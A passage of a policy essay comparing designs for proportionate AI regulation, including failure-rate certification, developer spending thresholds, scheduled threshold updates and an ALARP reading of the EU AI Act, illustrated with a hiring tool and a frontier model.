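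The required sample grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and the aviation limit of one in a billion, but they did not test a real system. With this bound and the same *α*, certifying that rate would take at least 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, far beyond any practical test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative. For simple pass/fail tests, under an exact calculation, 459 trials without a failure are enough to support a limit of 1%, but a limit of one in a billion would still require about 4.6 billion.

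A more basic problem for hiring is that the certificate measures consistency, and Levy and Perl say it does not cover fairness. A tool that always ranked women lower would pass if small changes to a CV never altered its ranking. An authority could instead count it as a failure when changing the name on a CV changes the ranking. This test would detect one kind of discrimination but miss a tool that penalises career breaks.

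The method is even less suited to the model just over the compute line, because it excludes deliberate attacks, which are a large part of systemic risk, and because a general-purpose model can receive an unlimited range of inputs. The bell-curve assumption also often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors, though in one check the estimates were still close to the true rates.

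Where the method works, it gives providers a clear target and lets them choose how to reach it. The authority can set a stricter limit for a medical device than for a hiring tool, and because the limit is a public number, anyone can object to it.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would draw the line around companies instead of models or uses. (Dean Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House science office.) Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They think five to ten US companies produce frontier systems.

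Under this test, the model's 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have no legal effect. The law would cover the developer's work on all its models, including small ones, if it spends $1.2 billion a year, but none of that work if it spends $300 million. Unlike California's revenue test, a spending test would cover a start-up that spends investors' money before it has any sales.

One advantage is that the law need not define a "new model", which is hard to do when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. The rules could also address dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

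Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties would be. The duties could range from disclosure, through requirements such as having a chief risk officer, to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. The design therefore specifies who is covered but does not itself guarantee that the duties fit the risk.

It would not cover a ranking tool from an ordinary software company. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such specialised systems to other laws, though they are wary of broad rules on how AI is used. They argue that under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

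A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious among so few developers. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models behind the frontier. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds for the related reason that the special risks come from the models, while the companies that make them vary considerably.

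### Fixed lines with scheduled updates

Arnold and Bernardo accept that any threshold will become outdated and want laws to plan for this. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and point out that California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, provided for little more than an inflation adjustment.

They expect three objections: that changes will surprise companies, that an agency will extend the law too far, and that it will lack the expertise to update the law well. Their remedies include reviews at fixed intervals, a named and properly staffed body to make the changes, and a purpose clause that limits the changes. Such a clause might confine the law to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a particular risk. The second condition would keep an older but still dangerous model in the class, whereas the EU's comparison with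 the most advanced models may not.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change both the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold. Article 7 allows it to add uses that are at least as risky as those already listed, and to remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, but sets no timetable.

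The Commission does not seem to have used either power so far. This means little for the high-risk list, because the duties attached to it have not started. The compute threshold is a better test because it dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and governments had urged an update. With a fixed review date, the Commission could still have kept the number, but it would have had to explain why publicly.

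If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the model at 1.1 × 10^25, and its developer would probably avoid all four systemic-risk duties, which would otherwise continue. Updating a threshold can put it in a better place, but crossing it still brings all the duties at once. The same is true of the ranking tool, since any use that stays on the high-risk list brings the full set of duties.

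Arnold and Bernardo therefore also suggest giving smaller developers only some of the duties, and exempting a model if months of use show that it has not added to a particular risk. Such exemptions would bring back case-by-case decisions, but only for developers that asked for them.

### Tailoring the existing duties without a new law

Some tailoring may be possible under the AI Act as it stands. The Act requires "appropriate" measures, human oversight that matches the risks, and an acceptable level of remaining risk. These terms can be read as close to a principle of British safety law called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

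Suppose a ranking tool serves a few shops that together receive 200 applications a year. A standard bias test costs €5,000, and continuous monitoring would cost €200,000 and find almost nothing more. On the ALARP reading, the provider must run the test but need not pay for the monitoring. A provider whose tool ranks a million applicants might need both. The Act also refers to the state of the art, so the requirements would rise as better tests appeared, without any change to the law.

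The wording does not fully support this reading. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost there. Novelli and colleagues also describe ALARP's place in EU law as controversial. The Commission took the UK to court over a similar phrase in UK workplace safety law, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the principle was compatible with the EU directive.

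Even if courts accepted the reading, it could only adjust duties that already apply, so the CV organiser's provider would still not have to test for bias. Its effect would also depend heavily on the technical standards, because providers that follow them can presume they comply. Standards that set one level of testing for everyone would leave little room for proportionality in practice.

### How the designs compare

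| Design | Predictability for companies | Cost to the regulator | Where lobbying would focus | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, then evaluation | Clear who must be tested, less clear what follows | High per system, but limited by the filter | The choice of tests and pass marks | Fast above the line, slow for systems the filter misses |
| Scored scenarios | Low | Very high | Every individual score | Fast in single cases |
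| Demonstrated failure rate | High once the limit exists | High at first, then moderate | The limit and the definition of failure | Fast for retests, slow for changing the limit |
| Developer-based rules | High | Moderate, with few companies to supervise | The spending threshold and the supervisor | Fast inside covered companies, slow for others |
| Scheduled updates | High between reviews | Fairly low | Each review | Months or years |
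| Proportionate reading of existing duties | Low until standards and rulings appear | Moderate | The technical standards | Slow |

These ratings are judgments, since no government seems to have tried any of the designs in full for AI. Scoring tailors duties most closely to the risk, but it would also be the hardest for a small authority to run. Companies would have a reason to contest every score, and the authority would often depend on those companies for the data. A single public failure rate attracts lobbying too, but journalists and campaigners can follow an argument about one number more easily than arguments about hundreds of separate assessments.

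For the largest models, an evaluation filter with scheduled updates looks like the most practical combination. It relies on a measurement developers already make, and it would let models that test well avoid most of the burden. Lawmakers could add developer-based rules for risks such as theft and sabotage. The combination works only if the evaluations can catch the dangerous models.

For hiring tools, requiring one bias test of every product under the recruitment entry would probably achieve more than moving the boundary of the high-risk class. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add this test, because the Commission could not introduce it on its own. Article 7 lets the Commission change which uses are on the list, and Article 2(13), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for limiting individual duties only for AI in regulated products.
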